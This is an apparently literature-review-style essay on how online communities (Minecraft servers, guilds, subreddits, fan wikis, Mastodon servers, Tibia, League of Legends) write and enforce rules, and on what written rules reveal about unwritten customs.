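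- A strategy describes something people can do, without telling them to do it. One subreddit's rules mention that the full list is in its wiki. Strategies made up 8.0 percent of the statements.
- A norm states what people should or must do, but names no consequence. One World of Warcraft server tells players never to share their account information. Norms made up 83.5 percent.
- A requirement is a norm with a stated consequence. One Minecraft server warns that anybody who uses hacked software will get a ban. Requirements made up the remaining 8.5 percent or so.

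The word "norm" is misleading in this classification because it means only a written "should" without a stated penalty, whether or not members back it. A notice telling visitors to replant the wheat would count as a norm even if nobody had read it, or if the administrator banned every visitor who ignored it. An unwritten custom against taking wheat would not appear in the data.

Because a large share of the rules are norms, Frey and colleagues infer that communities are reluctant to back their rules with punishment. They also suggest that online communities have little need for rules with explicit consequences. But a moderator can remove a post or ban its author whether or not the rule mentions a penalty, and most members know this. The researchers did not count violations, so their figures show how people write rules but not how often they enforce them.

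The overall shares also mostly describe Reddit, which supplied nearly all the written rules. Norms were at least twice as common as either alternative on all three platforms, but the World of Warcraft servers seemed to use more requirements than the others. Minecraft contributed very little text, which the researchers took from signs inside the game. These signs hold only about 60 characters and usually serve as labels, such as the name of a house. Only 83 of the 10,537 sign texts that coders read were rules, so it is normal for a field to have no sign about harvesting.

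Another problem is that the people who applied the classes often disagreed. The researchers trained 17 volunteers to label texts by hand and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The first round scored between 0.08 and 0.35. For the second round, the researchers kept the five volunteers whose labels were closest to a master list that the researchers had overseen. Alpha rose to 0.68 for whether a text was a rule statement, but only to 0.51 for whether it was a strategy, norm or requirement. Both scores are below the usual standard of 0.80.

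Some of this improvement must come from choosing people who already read the texts as the authors did. The five coders gave the same label in about 99 percent of cases, but alpha was 0.51 because nearly every statement is a norm, so coders can agree most of the time without making difficult distinctions. Similarly, the program that labelled the full collection was 88 percent accurate on the three classes, but a program that called every statement a norm might do almost as well. The finding that most written rules state no penalty is probably reliable, but small differences between platforms are not.

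### Do servers with similar rules have similar cultures?

*Institutional similarity drives cultural similarity among online communities* (Zhong and Frey, 2022) comes closest to studying custom. Zhong and Frey followed 1,097 Minecraft servers for about four months in 2016 and asked whether similar rules lead to similar cultures or the other way round.

Zhong and Frey had no record of how people behaved, so they measured culture by shared players. They counted two servers as culturally similar if the number of people who visited both in the same month was above the median. They counted two servers as having similar rules of a given type if both relied on that type of plugin to a similar extent. They then looked at pairs that were similar in one respect, checked how often they later became similar in the other, and compared this with how often it would happen if rules and shared players changed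 independently.

Pairs of servers with similar use of administrator plugins went on to share many players more often than expected. The probability was 0.146 higher (99 percent confidence interval 0.036 to 0.256). Pairs that already shared many players became more similar in their rules only slightly more often than expected, and the difference of 0.068 may be zero (99 percent confidence interval −0.052 to 0.188). Information plugins showed much the same pattern. Communication plugins showed no effect in either direction, and neither did economy plugins, which include Lockette and others that create private property.

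Zhong and Frey conclude that rules influence culture more than culture influences rules. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Only one of the two effects is distinguishable from zero, but that does not establish that it is larger, and the two intervals overlap a great deal. Server size could also explain part of the result, because large servers tend to have more plugins and, having more visitors, are more likely to have visitors in common. Zhong and Frey say their method made it difficult to account for this. In an earlier version of the paper (Zhong and Frey, 2020), they also acknowledge that the method allowed 64 comparisons and that they developed some of their theory after seeing results.

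Even a perfectly measured effect would describe where people play rather than what they consider acceptable. The earlier version concedes that the same person may visit two servers with different norms and adjust to each. Zhong and Frey argue that when a large group moves between the same two servers, the servers probably have something in common. That is reasonable, but the group could be moving between them because of a friend who plays on both or a shared interest in Pokémon. Players might freely harvest other people's wheat on one server and always ask first on the other, and the study would still count the two servers as culturally similar.

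The measure of rules has a similar weakness because it depends on how many plugins of each type a server uses, not which ones. Two servers could match on administrator plugins even if one uses them to undo vandalism and the other to search players' belongings.

### Why counting rules does not reveal custom

These studies show that communities with the same starting point can end up with very different rules. The Minecraft servers in the 2022 study began with the same defaults and had between one and 87 governance plugins. Size, age and participation explain little of this variation, which suggests that much of it comes from local circumstances or the administrator's preferences, although plugin counts are also a crude measure. An AI agent that had learned one server's coded rules could not safely assume that another server had the same ones.

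Customs may vary just as much, but the data cannot show it. Two servers could have identical plugins, including Lockette for chests, and nothing that protects crops. Anybody might be free to harvest a field and replant it on one server, while people on the other get angry if a visitor does not ask first. Every study described here would record the same rules for both. Locked chests would not help a newcomer tell the difference, because they could mean that members care about property in general or that anything left unlocked is free to take.

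It is unclear whether a server with few plugins has fewer customs. In the supplement to their preprint, Frey and Sumner point out that players on small servers often know each other offline, which may partly replace installed rules. If so, larger servers may need more plugins partly because custom works less well among strangers. Frey, Zhong and colleagues lean towards the opposite guess, that formal and informal rules grow together. They cannot test this because they did not measure unspoken norms, and they say they have no sense of how closely the rules in form match the rules in use. Rule counts also don't show how moderators judge individual cases.

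Some servers may already have better evidence. LogBlock's history would show who harvested a field and whether they replanted it. Combined with the chat and a list of bans, it could also show whether anybody objected. Researchers could then compare acts and responses, at least where players complained in the chat and not in private.

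## Family-friendly Minecraft servers and player guilds: written rules and moderators' judgement

A newcomer who reads "be respectful" on a server's website still doesn't know whether harvesting a stranger's wheat is disrespectful. On a moderated server, the moderators decide. *Beyond Mischief Managed* (Jagannath, 2021), a dissertation on Minecraft servers that present themselves as suitable for children, compares the written rules of 60 servers and reports interviews with 30 moderators, eight of them young people.

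The company behind Minecraft publishes 12 community rules, while the 60 servers in Jagannath's figures had written 1,920 of their own. This is a reason to think that self-regulating internet communities, at least in Minecraft, can still experiment with new forms of social organisation. *The Proto-Governance of Minecraft Servers* (2019) describes a widespread assumption that such communities no longer can.

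### What the servers wrote down

Jagannath sorted the rules into eight topics, and a rule could belong to more than one. The largest topic, with 761 rules, was how to play Minecraft on the server. For example, two servers allow fights only if both players consent. How to treat other people had 731 rules, such as not posting their personal information. Smaller topics were the ways staff use software to run the server (350), contact between players and staff (268), safety and accounts (186), what players can expect of staff (105) and appeals against bans (26). Only three servers had rules about purely technical controls, such as a ban on getting around the chat filter.

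Jagannath also recorded how each rule was worded and divided the servers into three groups. Family-friendly servers cater mainly to children. Mixed servers may include children but can allow adult language in some places. General servers do not specifically address children or families.

| Share of rules that... | Family-friendly (19 servers) | Mixed (21) | General (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| concern play inside Minecraft | 42% | 39% | 38% |
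| concern the treatment of other people | 39% | 36% | 39% |
| forbid something | 62% | 52% | 51% |
| mention wanted or permitted behaviour | 48% | 23% | 17% |
| give a reason | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| name a consequence or next step | 18% | 12% | 13% |

The two largest topics take up similar shares of the rules in all three groups. Family-friendly servers write more about how staff run the server and how players can contact them, and they give reasons much more often. A reason can help a newcomer judge cases that the rule doesn't mention. On a server called Cubeville, the rule against griefing adds that players should be able to leave a building and return without finding it destroyed. By that reasoning, tearing up a wheat field is clearly wrong, while harvesting it and replanting the seed might be acceptable.

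The differences between the groups are probably smaller than they appear in the table, because Jagannath used the rules to help decide which group a server belonged to. He classified 12 of the 19 family-friendly servers that way because of the pattern of their rules. Two servers, YAMS and Famcraft, supplied 201 of the group's 475 rules, so the percentages reflect those two more than the typical server.

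The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much a server has written down, because Jagannath counted each rule as the server had published it, regardless of length. The Sandlot's six rules average about 118 words each and PonylandMC's 14 average about six, so the Sandlot has roughly eight times as much text.

### Rules that leave the decision to moderators

Some administrators openly reserve interpretation of the rules for themselves. On Indiesquish, harsh swearing leads to an immediate ban, and administrators "reserve the right to decide what is considered harsh". Staff on SHFT can use their own discretion regardless of the listed rules. CasualCraft prohibits adult content because children play there, but also threatens to mute anybody who is "annoying/childish", and children can't learn from that wording how much childish behaviour is allowed.

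In its rules, Famcraft invites players to ask staff if they are unsure whether they can use a game modification. Asking when unsure would be a good policy for an AI agent too, as long as it doesn't ask too often, since Famcraft also forbids persistent hassling of staff.

In 57 hours of interviews, Jagannath spoke to 22 adults and eight young people from 11 servers, including moderators who described how they use this discretion. Moderators on at least five servers discuss among themselves whether to ban somebody or respond in another way. They also described different styles within the same team and considered this an advantage. Fredi, a senior administrator on Cubeville, reasons with troublemakers but is fairly stern, while a colleague uses humour and kindness. LLaine, who moderates the same server and works in daycare, lets children try to settle an argument first and steps in if somebody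 complains or is being ignored. LLaine is also careful about judging chat messages, because young players misspell words or type in capitals without meaning anything by it.

Moderators also said that consistency was essential. Cubeville has banned its own assistant administrators and treats LLaine's daughter like everyone else. Moderators can be consistent and still use their own judgement if they agree on what counts as a violation and differ only in how they respond. But a newcomer sees only the response. If Fredi reprimands one player and a colleague jokes with another, the newcomer may wrongly infer that only the first player broke a rule.

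Players' ages could add to the confusion. If moderators are gentler with players they think are young, an onlooker who doesn't know they are considering age will see players treated differently for the same act. Twelve of the adult moderators said they generally know players' ages from application forms or from how players type and behave. But Fredi's team had mistaken a patient teenager for an adult, and a moderator on The Sandlot suspected that a player registered as 13 was really eight or nine.

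### Warnings, lessons and bans

Under one server's rules, staff will warn players before punishing them, "with exceptions". Cubeville and OhanaCraft have a quiet room where moderators can take children who need help. The Sandlot displays its rules on the walls of a room inside the game, so moderators can remind players of them there.

The best account of learning from correction comes from Elbereth, a teenage moderator on OhanaCraft who had once been seen as a bit of a troublemaker. Elbereth used to bend the rules during role-play, for example by getting other players to break things. After staff repeated the same corrections many times, Elbereth made an effort to remember the rules and mostly stopped breaking them. Staff later invited Elbereth to join them. An immediate ban would have ended this process before Elbereth learned much.

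Elbereth had also been guilty of "mini-modding", or telling other players what to do as if one were a moderator. Minecraft servers often prohibit this because it causes quarrels. Where players obey such a rule, newcomers have fewer chances to learn from other members' rebukes. An AI agent that had learned the rules correctly could still cause offence by pointing out others' violations.

Moderators can also prevent violations instead of punishing them. The Sandlot has an arena where players fight by mutual consent. Some players left early when they were about to lose, which upset their opponents, so the moderators built a dome over the arena to keep everyone inside until the fight ended. On Cubeville, players sometimes took items they thought were up for trade before the owner had agreed, so Fredi built a trading device that requires both sides to accept.

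In both cases, moderators turned an expectation about fair play into a coded rule. This protects players but hides the expectation from anyone who joins later. A newcomer who has only traded through Fredi's device may not realise that taking an item early would anger people, and could take one early on a server without the device.

The unwritten rules that moderators enforce are harder to identify. Jagannath left tacit knowledge out of the interview study because studying it would require observation, and the dissertation describes few individual rulings. In one case, though, moderators put a judgement into words. The Sandlot's team was about to introduce a rule that young people could keep sharing pictures of art, food and pets on its private forum, but not photographs of themselves. The moderators worried about self-esteem and about the older adults who could see the pictures. Before the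 change, a newcomer who looked through the forum would have had no reason to expect moderators to treat a selfie differently from a photograph of a cat.

These accounts come from moderators describing their own work, and they volunteered to talk about servers whose reputation depends on being safe and friendly. The written rules are also partly addressed to parents. Jagannath cites a less flattering 2018 study, in which Slovak and colleagues analysed the logs of a Minecraft server for children and found that moderators mostly dealt with conflict by monitoring and punishing players. That study doesn't show that Jagannath's interviewees were wrong about their own servers, but logs from those servers would be better evidence of how often they warn, teach or ban.

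### Where newcomers can and cannot see sanctions

Moderators can make themselves invisible in the game, and they discuss cases on internal forums or private channels. Cubeville publishes a list of banned players, which people sometimes check when a friend is missing. Players can also mistake other events for sanctions. One family-friendly server warns that its chat filter sometimes blocks harmless messages, so a player whose message disappears is not necessarily in trouble.

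Many communities use Discord, a service for text, voice and video chat, alongside the game. Koung, Gui and Kou (2026) interviewed 16 American teenagers who use it while playing. Their paper, *Gaming Together on Discord*, describes a "platform gap", in which no single moderation system covers everything that happens, so abuse can continue as players move between services. If a player ruins a building in Minecraft and the owner complains on Discord, the game's records will show the violation but not the complaint, and an observer could wrongly conclude that nobody minded.

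Koung and colleagues accepted only teenagers who could recall a risky experience on Discord, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common such experiences are. The interviews also concern players, not the moderators who have to decide what to do.

### What guilds and clans put in writing

Player groups in other games face similar problems. Johansson and Verhagen (2010), in *And Justice for All*, compared the rules of 20 guilds in online role-playing games, most often World of Warcraft, with those of ten clans, which are teams in shooting games such as Counter-Strike. They found the groups through web searches and kept those with reasonably structured rules, so the sample excludes groups that relied on custom alone.

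The guilds and clans most often demanded decent behaviour. Eighteen of the guilds required respect for other players, and all ten clans had rules on conduct. Thirteen guilds and five clans asked members to be good "ambassadors" for the group. Racist or sexist remarks usually led to expulsion. Johansson and Verhagen see these lists as implicit rules that players had needed to make explicit.

Other rules depended on the type of game. Players in shooting games can easily change their names between matches, so half the clans required members to keep the same name and display the clan's tag. Names in role-playing games are more permanent, but groups have to divide the treasure they win together, so many guilds use a points system in which members earn credit and spend it on equipment.

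Rules also varied with players' motives. Serious clans held compulsory training, while casual ones put "family first, the clan second". Guilds that specialised in raids, which are difficult group missions, were the most likely to schedule activities and regulate treasure. Of the two guilds with no general rule on respect, one was devoted to role-play and accepted almost any conduct that fitted a character's story, and the other was a group of old friends who thought rules were there to be broken. Either might tolerate an insult that would get someone expelled from most guilds.

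Johansson and Verhagen point out that their data cannot show how groups used these rules in practice. The rules are also more than fifteen years old, so they are better evidence of how much groups can differ than of what guilds require today.

### One rule, several offences

The wording of a rule such as "no griefing" may reveal little about what it forbids. On Cubeville, the reason given with the rule makes clear that it protects what players have built. In the shooting-game clans, griefing typically means deliberately killing a teammate. A newcomer who had learned the rule on Cubeville would know that griefing is bad, but wouldn't know what to avoid in Counter-Strike, where there may be nothing to build and killing opponents is the point of the game.

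The clans also differ from Cubeville in how they respond to an offence. They expel a member who clearly meant to kill a teammate. If the intention is unclear, some clans consider whether the player apologised and understood the mistake, and may overlook the act unless it keeps happening. In Cubeville's rules, an apology may help a player return after a ban. An onlooker in a clan might see two players shoot their teammates and only one of them expelled, because the other apologised.

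Some clans consider it griefing for one player to eliminate the whole opposing team alone. Johansson and Verhagen suggest that this may upset teammates who had no chance to contribute. This rule would be hard to guess from the usual definition of griefing as spoiling other people's play, since the player has just won the match for the team.

In guilds, the corresponding offence is often "ninja looting", which means taking treasure that should have gone to someone else in the group. Seven of the 20 guilds had a rule against it. One guild listed it among other offences and added "any other kind of unethical behavior", which leaves the leaders to judge what else counts.

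The meaning of an act can also depend on where it happens. One server in Jagannath's interviews set aside an island where children could break things built there. A newcomer who watched only the island might conclude that the whole server tolerated destruction. To learn the rule, the newcomer would have to see what players break, where they break it and how moderators react.

The number of sanctions for an offence does not show how seriously players take it. In *Demystifying guilds*, Verhagen and Johansson (2009) classified offences in World of Warcraft by how likely someone is to punish them. They considered sanctions likely for ninja looting but unlikely for harassment between members of opposing factions, because the victims have little power over the offender. These are the researchers' judgements, not measured enforcement rates, but the reasoning is plausible.

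New software can change the enforcement rate even when players' views stay the same. Verhagen and Johansson recount a raid in which somebody went too close to a monster and nearly got the whole group killed. The leader spotted the mistake using a program that displayed how hostile the monsters were towards the group, and announced penalties for anyone who repeated it. Without the program, members might have been just as annoyed but not known whom to blame.

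### Guessing a bot's rule from its reactions

Jagannath's last study provides a small example of how people learn rules, although it was not designed to test this. In early 2021, Jagannath added a bot to OhanaCraft's Discord server. The bot gave a thumbs-up to any message containing a word from a fixed list, such as "good" or "thanks". It reported messages with negative words only to staff, to avoid shaming anyone in public.

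Members noticed the bot within a day of its first public reactions and began to experiment. One typed "good", "sorry", "happy", "forgive" and "love", got a reaction to each, and wondered whether they had to be positive or could just add "good" to any sentence. A moderator tried "friend" and "positive", which were not on the list, and joked that the bot didn't like them. Members also noticed when Jagannath removed "lol" from the list.

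The bot rewarded kind words, whether or not the message was kind. It approved of "I'm good at being chaotic", and members worked out that it would probably also approve of "I'm not sorry". It was reasonable at first to think that the bot rewarded kindness, because kind messages often contain kind words. An observer who had seen only ordinary friendly messages would have had much less reason to doubt that explanation.

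The members had several advantages over someone learning a custom, because the bot responded immediately and in public, it applied the same rule every time, and wrong guesses had no penalty. Someone who tested "no griefing" by damaging one building after another would have few of these advantages.

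## Subreddits, fan wikis and Fediverse servers: why communities write rules

An administrator who puts up a sign against taking wheat may have copied it, along with the rest of the rules page, from a larger server where people stole wheat, even if nobody on the administrator's own server has taken any. A newcomer needs some idea of why people write rules before treating them as a record of custom.

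For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 volunteer leaders of online communities in the summer of 2022 about why communities write rules. Nine ran subreddits, and 14 ran wikis on Fandom, a site where fans document games, books and other subjects. Seventeen ran servers in the Fediverse, a network of independent servers whose members can read and answer each other's posts. Most of these servers used the Mastodon software.

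Kiene and colleagues wanted to know why so many communities have similar rules, so they grouped communities by the wording of their rules and recruited leaders from those groups. This suits a study of similarity, but it probably makes copying look more common than it is. The interviewers also asked leaders directly whether they had looked at other communities when choosing their rules. The sample had no communities without written rules.

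### How leaders adopt and change rules

Kiene and colleagues identify seven processes. The first three in this list produce a community's original rules, and the rest change them later.

1. Searching for templates. The leader of a Lego wiki always starts from another community's rules. A lawyer who runs a regional server in the United States compared this to reading existing contracts before drafting a new one.
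2. Copying. The leader of a Fediverse server for musicians copied most or all of the rules of the flagship Mastodon server, which the software's creator runs.
3. Customising. The administrators of a comic-book wiki studied other wikis' policies on images, decided which parts suited them and adjusted the rest.
4. Running into problems. On a wiki about fashion trends, newcomers began writing articles about their own personal style. The leaders banned such articles because they made the wiki less reliable.
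5. Becoming aware that the rules need to change. Members complain, or leaders notice a gap while enforcing the existing rules. They may still do nothing about it. The leaders of a subreddit for Korean drama had no time to improve their rules until the COVID-19 pandemic kept them at home.
6. Deliberating. A leader of a wiki about a multiplayer game tests each proposal against borderline cases to see whether moderators could enforce it.
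7. Deciding. A cybersecurity subreddit surveyed its members about company blogs that contain advertising. Members preferred labelling to removal, so anyone who posts an educational article with such advertising must now label it "Corporate Blog".

Not every community goes through all seven. Many Fediverse leaders copied a complete set of rules and never changed it.

Who decides on a rule affects what a newcomer can infer from it. Fediverse leaders usually decided alone, and some justified this by saying that they pay for the server. Their rules are good evidence of what the leaders want, but members may never have discussed them. Even a vote may not show that members agree. On a subreddit where people exchange plants by mail, many polls about changing a rule end in a near tie. The leaders then wait a month and ask again, so a rule can stay in force even though about half the voters want to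 change it.

### Rules for members and rules for outsiders

Kiene and colleagues distinguish operational reasons for a rule, which concern problems inside the community, from relational ones, which mostly concern how the community appears to others. The plant exchange's reason was clearly operational, since its former leaders had done nothing to protect members from scams, and participation fell. Their replacements required photographs to verify the plants and the use of a payment service that protects buyers. During the pandemic, a regional subreddit received so many posts on the same subject that its moderators confined them to a single thread. A newcomer who read these rules could correctly infer that the problems had occurred and that people minded.

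One relational reason for writing rules is to gain legitimacy with other communities. A Fediverse administrator can block another server entirely, so that members of the two servers can no longer exchange posts. Leaders therefore adopt familiar rules partly to show other administrators that they moderate responsibly. One leader chose the flagship server's rules because they made sense and many other servers referred to them. Some leaders also sign a shared covenant on moderation.

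Another relational reason is to establish an identity. One moderator helps run two question-and-answer subreddits: Explain Like I'm Five, which has strict rules to keep answers rigorous, and No Stupid Questions, which allows discussion to be as open as possible. On Fandom, the DC comics wiki keeps fan fiction out of its discussions, but the Marvel comics wiki allows it. A DC wiki leader complained about newcomers who expect the Marvel rules. An AI agent that had learned what is acceptable on one wiki could easily make the same mistake on the other.

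Legitimacy mattered mainly to Fediverse leaders, and identity mainly to leaders on Reddit and Fandom. Kiene and colleagues suggest this is because only Fediverse communities can block one another. Reddit and Fandom also have site-wide rules, so leaders there have less need to prove that their community is respectable. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small number of interviews with people describing their own motives.

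Both kinds of reason can apply to the same rule. The ban on fan fiction distinguishes the DC wiki from its neighbour and keeps out posts that the wiki's leaders find disruptive. A newcomer usually can't tell from the wording which reason mattered more.

### When a rule has no custom behind it, and the reverse

A leader who copies a whole page of rules may include prohibitions on things that nobody in the new community has ever done. Other leaders may hardly know what their text contains. *Trust and Friction* (2025), a study of privacy in the Fediverse, found that 82 percent of 803 servers used the privacy policy that Mastodon generates automatically. Administrators interviewed for the study rarely edited this policy, and some hadn't realised they had one. Administrators often keep default software settings too. According to *Will Admins Cope?* (2023), 66.9 percent of servers running Pleroma,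 another Fediverse program, had only the default moderation settings enabled.

These figures cover privacy policies and software settings, not rules about how members should treat each other, so they don't show that leaders ignore the conduct rules they copy. Kiene and colleagues did not measure enforcement. Leaders who copy a ban on hate speech to reassure other administrators have an extra reason to enforce it, because those administrators may block a server that tolerates hate speech.

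A learner could learn more from where a community's rules differ from its template. The leader who copied the flagship server's rules for musicians later limited how often people could promote an event, because advertisements were crowding out conversation. An AI agent that compared the two lists would have good reason to think the added rule was a response to something that had happened there.

Some people already read rules in a similar way. One user in *Trust and Friction* joined a server because its rules named specific kinds of transphobic behaviour, which the user took as a sign that the administrators were serious and experienced. This inference is reasonable, but an inexperienced administrator can copy a detailed rule as easily as a vague one.

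Communities also have little reason to write down a custom that members hardly ever break. The lawyer's server almost never let people register freely, and the lawyer said it had never needed to change its rules. *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) reports, based on interviews, that small subreddits with like-minded members can rely on shared norms instead of formal rules and enforce those norms with votes and personal rebukes. A newcomer to such a group may find nothing written about the customs that members take most seriously.

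Several leaders interviewed by Kiene and colleagues described writing down existing practices. The comic-book wiki had accumulated so many unwritten rules that its administrators overhauled the whole list to include them. A subreddit moderator said the team sometimes finds that its rules don't reflect how it has been enforcing them, and rewrites them to match. Because these rules were updated only after practice had changed, a newcomer arriving just before a rewrite would learn more from the moderators' decisions than from the rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) similarly finds that Reddit moderators apply criteria that the official rules don't state.

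Members may pay little attention to written rules. Most of the people interviewed for *WallStreetBets* (2021), a study of a subreddit about trading shares, were not very familiar with the subreddit's rules, which moderators often enforced unevenly. One participant didn't know the rules but assumed that their behaviour was acceptable because they had never got into trouble, an inference that is reliable only if moderators usually act on violations.

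### Do communities copy each other's rules?

Archived rules can show whether similar rules spread in a pattern consistent with what the leaders said. Van Koevering and colleagues collected old versions of the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. They tested what made one subreddit more likely to adopt a type of rule that another already had, comparing subreddits in pairs.

Subreddits on similar topics were more likely to adopt the same rules against spam and off-topic posts. Subreddits that shared moderators were also more likely to have the same rules against off-topic posts, but less likely to have the same rules on harassment or advertising. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that moderators can easily reuse a general rule in another community, while rules on harassment and advertising need more adjustment. Subreddits with many users in common were never significantly more likely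 to adopt the same rules, and for several types of rule they were less likely to. This fits the interviews in which leaders said they used rules to distinguish their community from a neighbour with the same audience.

The archive cannot show whether anyone read another subreddit's rules. Two communities about the same game may attract the same kind of spam and ban it independently. Leaders said in interviews that they copied rules, which makes copying more believable, but the interviews come from a small sample that Kiene and colleagues chose for its similar rules.

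New subreddits also seem to start with more rules than they once did. Of the subreddits whose rules were first archived from 2011 to 2013, 37 to 51 percent of each year's group had few rules of any kind. That share was much lower in later years, when more subreddits started with rules on civility or content. The first archived page may date from long after a community began, so the founder may not have written some of these early rules. Still, a long list of rules on a new forum is weak evidence that its members have already had many disputes.

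Rules about enforcement changed most often relative to how common they were, while rules on harassment and off-topic posts changed least. A newcomer relying on an old copy of the rules would therefore be more likely to misjudge how moderators respond than whether they object to harassment.

### How rules change with the size of a Mastodon server

If administrators write rules mainly to impress people on other servers, servers with more connections might have more rules. Muralidharan and colleagues tested a similar idea using 28,910 rules they collected in August 2024 from 6,660 Mastodon servers, which ranged in size from one user to more than two million.

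On average, a server with ten times as many users had 34 percent more rules, with 53 percent more words and 23 percent more topics in total. Its rules were also harder to read, by about eight points on a 100-point scale. A server with ten times as many connections to other servers had only about 9 percent more rules. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main concerns on servers of all sizes.

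Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a community's internal needs shape its rules more than its connections do. Leaders may still want legitimacy. A new server with few connections may copy a respectable set of rules to attract more connections, and a short list may be enough to reassure other administrators. Larger servers are also more visible, so outside pressure could explain part of the effect of size.

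As with Minecraft plugins, it is unclear whether growth leads to rules or the reverse. The data come mostly from a single point in time, and detailed rules can attract members, as they did the user in *Trust and Friction*. The data also exclude every server that returned no rules, so they cannot show whether small servers without written rules rely on unwritten customs.

Muralidharan and colleagues could follow only 60 servers over time. Between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were leaving Twitter for Mastodon, 11 of the 60 changed the topics their rules covered. Five did so in the following year. This agrees with the Fediverse leaders who said they rarely change their rules, although the measure would miss a rule that was reworded without changing its topic. On a server that has gained many members since its founder wrote the rules, the rules may reflect the founder's expectations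 more than the present members' customs.

### Rules and members' opinions of their moderators

Rules may affect how members, as well as outsiders, see a community's leaders. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) compared 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits with what members wrote about how moderators ran those subreddits, using data from April 2018 to December 2023. A language model sorted the rules by tone, target and topic, and another program found 3.8 million posts and comments about governance and classified their attitude. On average, 11 percent were positive, 57 percent neutral and 32 percent negative.

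Leibmann and colleagues compared subreddits with and without each type of rule, after weighting them to make the two groups similar in size and topic. The share of positive comments was 1.83 percentage points higher in subreddits with rules about who could take part, such as requiring moderators to approve users first. Comments were also more favourable in subreddits with rules that told members what to do, but less favourable in those with prohibitions or rules that mentioned bans.

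A subreddit with frequent fights probably needs more prohibitions and has angrier members, however its rules are worded. Weighting by size and topic would not remove this difference, so moderators might not win members over by rephrasing "don't be mean" as "be nice".

The study also compared comments from the year before and the year after a subreddit added a rule, across 6,645 such cases. At first, the share of positive comments rose by 0.61 percentage points and the share of negative comments fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither share was clearly different from its level before the rule. Leibmann and colleagues suggest that members were responding partly to seeing that moderators were paying attention. If so, a new rule could improve opinions even if moderators seldom enforced it.

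However, moderators who add a rule may also be answering complaints and removing more spam, and members may like that more than the rule. Leibmann and colleagues did not compare these subreddits with similar ones that left their rules unchanged. They measured attitudes to governance in general, and only among people who chose to comment publicly. They also did not record whether moderators enforced the new rules, so a newcomer who saw members welcome a ban on memes would still need to check whether memes stayed up.

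## Tibia and League of Legends: what punishments and player verdicts reveal

Moderators often punish people in private, which makes it hard to check whether they enforce a rule. In two online games, enforcement was public enough for researchers to study. The company behind Tibia announced its mass bans and discussed them with players on its forums, while League of Legends let players read the evidence against other players and vote on whether to punish them.

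### Tibia: a forbidden practice that spread

Tibia is an online role-playing game in which players kill monsters to raise their characters' levels and collect gold. This takes many hours, so some players use a bot, a program that moves the character, attacks monsters and picks up the loot. Rule 3c of the game forbids bots. *On Crimes and Punishments in Virtual Worlds* (De Paoli and Kerr, 2011) examines what happened when the penalties failed to stop players from using them.

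In 2008, Cipsoft, the company that runs Tibia, relied on a few volunteers to enforce all its rules on some 70 servers. If they caught a player using a bot, the player got a one-month ban and a warning that expired after six months. If the player offended again during that time, the account was deleted. But players who came back after a ban kept all the levels and gold that the bot had earned them. One player compared this to a bank robber who spends a month in jail and keeps the money.

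These players mostly tried to persuade the company to act, unlike the City of Heroes players who punished Twixt themselves. In January 2008, a player called Shelbz started a forum thread proposing that Cipsoft delete the account of anyone who used a bot, and the discussion grew to 250 pages. A year later, Cipsoft introduced an automatic detection tool and banned about 5,000 accounts in the first wave. During 2010 the total passed 100,000, in a game with roughly 1.3 million accounts.

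Players welcomed the bans but kept complaining about the penalty. In January 2010, Cipsoft made the warning permanent, so a second serious offence at any time would lead to deletion. Players had proposed this on the forums, and Cipsoft said it was responding to their requests. It did not adopt their harsher proposals to delete accounts at the first offence or take away the levels and gold.

Some Tibia players who used bots seem to have wanted everyone to keep the rule against them. Several forum posters said that honest players felt forced to use bots because they could not keep up without them, and Cipsoft described the same motive. A newcomer in 2008, seeing many players use bots and few suffer any lasting loss, could easily have concluded that players didn't mind bots and ignored the rule just as EVE Online players routinely ignore their game's ban on threats.

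Bicchieri's definition of a social norm allows that players may stop following a norm against bots once bots are common, even if they still think using bots is wrong. De Paoli and Kerr write that ineffective punishment turns a violation into "an accepted behaviour", but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that players came to expect the violation.

That evidence comes mainly from 1,485 pages of forum discussion. De Paoli and Kerr acknowledge that they cannot generalise from the posters to all players. People who were happy to use bots had little reason to say so on a forum run by the company that could ban them. The study therefore shows that a persistent group objected to bots, but not how large it was.

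The posters disagreed more about the penalty than about the offence. Some wanted to give offenders a second chance, while others thought it unfair that Cipsoft had applied the permanent warning to people already serving a temporary one. Players also pointed out that many bot users paid for premium accounts, which gave Cipsoft a reason to be lenient. A mild penalty is therefore weak evidence that players consider an offence minor.

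### How the League of Legends Tribunal worked

League of Legends is a game of short matches between two teams of five, often made up of strangers. In May 2011 its company, Riot Games, introduced a system called the Tribunal, in which players judged other players' conduct. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, and Kou and Nardi (2014), in *Governance in League of Legends*, describe how it worked:

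1. Report. After a match, players could report one another under ten categories, such as verbal abuse or "intentional feeding", which means deliberately dying to the other team. They could add a short comment.
2. Case file. If a player collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, the Tribunal opened a case. The file contained up to five of the reported matches, with the reports, the scores and everything the players had typed during play. It left out their names and any chat before or after the match.
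3. Vote. Experienced players could read the file and vote to punish or pardon, or skip the case. They could review up to 20 cases a day and could not discuss them within the Tribunal.
4. Verdict. The majority decided. Reviewers could later look up the result and whether the majority had been ordinary, strong or overwhelming. Riot did not disclose where it drew these lines or how many votes a case needed.
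5. Penalty. Riot suspended guilty players, for as little as a day for a first offence and permanently for some later ones. It also sent them a "reform card", a link to the evidence that they could share with others.

### Vague rules and players' norms

In its written rules, the Summoner's Code, Riot told players to support their team and show "grace in defeat", but did not say which acts this ruled out. Riot deliberately left the details to players. A designer told Kou and Nardi that the company used the Tribunal partly to find out what behaviour players considered appropriate.

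Players worked out many of the details on Riot's forums. A new reviewer asked why anyone had reported a player for verbal abuse when the player's only message was "gg noobs". Players customarily type "gg", for "good game", at the end of a match, but "noobs" is an insulting word for beginners. Others explained that adding "noobs" was like kicking someone already down. A newcomer who had seen only the friendly version could easily have missed the insult.

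The customs also changed while the written rule stayed the same. One player recalled that two years earlier, teams had no standard way to divide roles. By the time of the interview, players could report a teammate for not supporting the team if that person ignored the standard roles.

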